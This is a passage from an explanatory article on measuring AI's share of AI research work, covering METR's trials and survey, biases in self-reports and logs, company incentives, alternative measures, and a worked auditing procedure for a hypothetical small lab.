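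METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true time saving is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants did not submit some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

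In an invented example, a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI. Together they take 56 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 64%. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, it will show no saving.

Self-reported gains therefore tend to be too high, while gains measured in trials that let people withhold tasks tend to be too low. The results also depend on the question asked. In METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, people reported larger gains in speed than in value. The median respondent recalled a gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026 and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. The first trial measured a slowdown around March 2025, though it studied different people and measured time instead of value.

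METR found other reasons for caution about its survey. It worded two questions about value so that the answers should match, but the answers differed noticeably. Seven people reported gains of ten times or more on at least two measures of value. METR could find public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may not be typical.

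A lab can suspect inflated answers when reported gains in speed are far larger than reported gains in value, or when the gains don't appear in finished work. METR recommends that companies define the gain in terms of value and ask managers or productivity researchers about their colleagues, since these observers may judge more soberly than people assessing themselves. But managers who have argued for spending on AI may also have reasons to see large gains.

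### Work that logs miss

Software logs depend less on memory, but most of the work they miss is done by people, so log-based estimates of AI's share of the work will usually be too high. A sign of this is a week in which logged hours fall well short of the hours people worked.

Logs can count human time more than once. In METR's second trial, some developers found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an agent ran. If a researcher supervises three agents for an hour and records an hour for each, the log will contain three human hours instead of one, and AI will seem to save less time than it does.

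Counts of finished work have the opposite weakness. Becker and colleagues point out that developers can split one code change into several smaller ones, which raises the count without any extra work. The counting effect therefore applies to records of output as well as lists of tasks.

Careful logging takes effort. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, or 29% of the time the developers in their study worked, in steps of about ten seconds. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI systems could now do this kind of labelling, although staff may object to software that monitors their screens.

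### The company's interest in the result

A company may want to look more or less automated than it is. Toner and colleagues note that companies have some incentive to share information selectively to attract investment. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could instead understate automation because they fear government intervention. Individual researchers may also play down AI's part in important decisions to protect their reputations.

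An error can come from how a single missing answer is counted. Anthropic stated in its February 2026 risk report that none of the 16 people surveyed thought Claude Opus 4.6 met the company's threshold. METR (2026) objected that one of the 16 never directly answered and was counted as a "no". Treating that answer as missing gives 0 of 15, and treating it as a "yes" gives 1 of 16, or 6%. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

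Warning signs include definitions that change between reports, categories that disappear, and surveys published without their questions. Redwood Research complained that the public knew almost nothing about how Anthropic ran the survey behind its fourfold productivity figure.

Outside checks help, but how much they help depends on their terms. METR disclosed that Anthropic had the right to stop it from publishing its review of the February report, although Anthropic removed nothing. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive details. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire outside organisations to collect the data with a standard method, which would also make companies easier to compare.

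### Measures that need no task list

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation in AI research and its effects. Four of them describe how a company uses its people, computers and money, so nobody has to rate a list of tasks.

| Measure | Possible sign of automation | Other explanations | Error it helps to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time, from tracking software | More time directing and checking AI | New company priorities | Old weights, and effort moving to other work |
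| Number of researchers, by team | Fewer researchers | Funding and the job market | Changes in the mix of staff |
| Division of computing power | A larger share for the company's own AI agents | More efficient models, or changes in customer demand | Inflated self-reports, and AI work that logs miss |
| Capital share | A larger share of research spending on computing | Bigger training runs, or new prices | Selective reporting |

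The time records are probably the most useful, because they can supply the weights for a task-based measure. They would also show how much time researchers spend on coding, which Kwa had to guess. The hours still have to be sorted into categories, and Chan and colleagues suggest eleven, such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. But sorting an hour into a category is much easier than judging how far AI has automated the work done in it.

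The number of researchers is harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable until automation is complete, as in Gans and Goldfarb's model, so a heavily automated company might keep hiring. Toner and colleagues add that companies could sideline people well before they stop employing them. For tracking automation, staff numbers are mainly useful for keeping the mix of teams fixed.

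The capital share is

computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

A lab that spends $300 million on computing and $100 million on staff has a capital share of 75%. If it doubles its computing budget for one large training run, the share rises to 86%, although AI does no more of the research. Chan and colleagues suggest reading the capital share together with the division of computing power, which shows whether the money went on training or on running AI agents. Companies already track research spending for budgets and taxes, so the capital share is one of the easiest measures to produce and check.

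Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures lag, because they record automation that has already happened. The measures are still useful for checking a lab's figures. If a lab reports that AI's share of the work has tripled but its agents use the same share of computing power as before, the report is hard to believe unless the agents now need much less computing power to do the same work.

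### A checking procedure for a small lab

A lab can limit most of these errors without a large budget. For example, a hypothetical lab has 25 researchers who work a total of 1,000 hours a week. In January it lists four broad tasks, divides each into two detailed ones, and keeps the list unchanged from then on. For one week in January and one in July, researchers keep a diary of what has their attention, including conversations and thinking away from the computer. They do not record how long agents run in the background.

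Two raters, one of them from outside the company, then judge separately whether AI leads each task. The table gives their July ratings.

| Broad task | Detailed task | January hours | July hours | AI leads, according to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Routine code | 250 | 60 | Both raters |
| Code | Core training code | 150 | 190 | Neither |
| Experiments | Watching runs | 150 | 30 | Both raters |
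| Experiments | Finding causes of failures | 100 | 130 | Neither |
| Analysis | Charts and tables | 70 | 20 | Both raters |
| Analysis | Interpreting results | 80 | 110 | Neither |
| Planning | Drafting documents | 60 | 30 | Rater A only |
| Planning | Meetings and decisions | 140 | 210 | Neither |
| Added in July | Reviewing agents' work | 0 | 180 | Neither |
| Added in July | Building dashboards | 0 | 40 | Both raters |

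The raters also judge each of the four broad tasks as a whole. Rater A thinks AI leads code and experiments, while rater B thinks it leads only code. In January, both agreed that AI led only in watching runs, which took 15% of the hours.

| Method | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Broad tasks, January hours | 65% | 40% |
| Detailed tasks, January hours | 53% | 47% |
| Detailed tasks and additions, July hours | 18% | 15% |

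The raters are 25 points apart on the broad tasks and 6 points apart on the detailed ones. AI leads some parts of code and experiments but not others, so a single rating for either one depends heavily on the rater. Because the gap on the broad tasks is so large, the lab should rely on the detailed list. If the two lists had given similar results, the lab could have saved time by rating only the broad tasks.

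The last row shows why the lab keeps the January hours. With July hours, the share is 15% to 18%, about the same as in January, because people have moved to work that AI does not lead. The July hours are still worth publishing because they describe what people now do.

To check whether their standards have changed, the lab gives both raters 20 unlabelled pieces of work from January. In January, rater A said AI had led 3 of them, and now says 5. Rater B said 3 both times. A difference of two pieces is weak evidence, but rater A may have become readier to say that AI led the work, which could explain why A's share is higher than B's.

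Next, an auditor who has not seen the ratings examines 100 finished pieces of work. The lab samples each task in proportion to its January hours, so 25 pieces are routine code and 14 come from meetings and decisions. The auditor reads the agents' logs and the edit history, and asks the people involved who did what. AI led 44 of the 100 pieces, with a 95% range of about 34% to 54%. In an identical audit in January, AI led 16, with a range of 9% to 23%. At an hour per piece, an audit takes 100 hours, while the staff work about 26,000 hours in half a year. The lab can therefore audit twice a year and use the quicker ratings in between.

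The lab also logs the date and reason for each addition. In July the two new tasks take 220 hours, or 22% of the week. Once added tasks pass a preset limit, such as a quarter of all hours, the lab writes a new core list. It then rates the same month's work on both lists so readers can see how much of any change comes from the list. Statisticians do something similar when they update the basket of goods behind a price index.

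In its July report, the lab writes that AI led between 34% and 54% of the work its researchers did in January, up from between 9% and 23%. The ranges do not overlap, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the rise. The lab publishes the ratings, both sets of hours, the log of additions and the auditor's results with this claim, so outsiders can recalculate the range using different choices.
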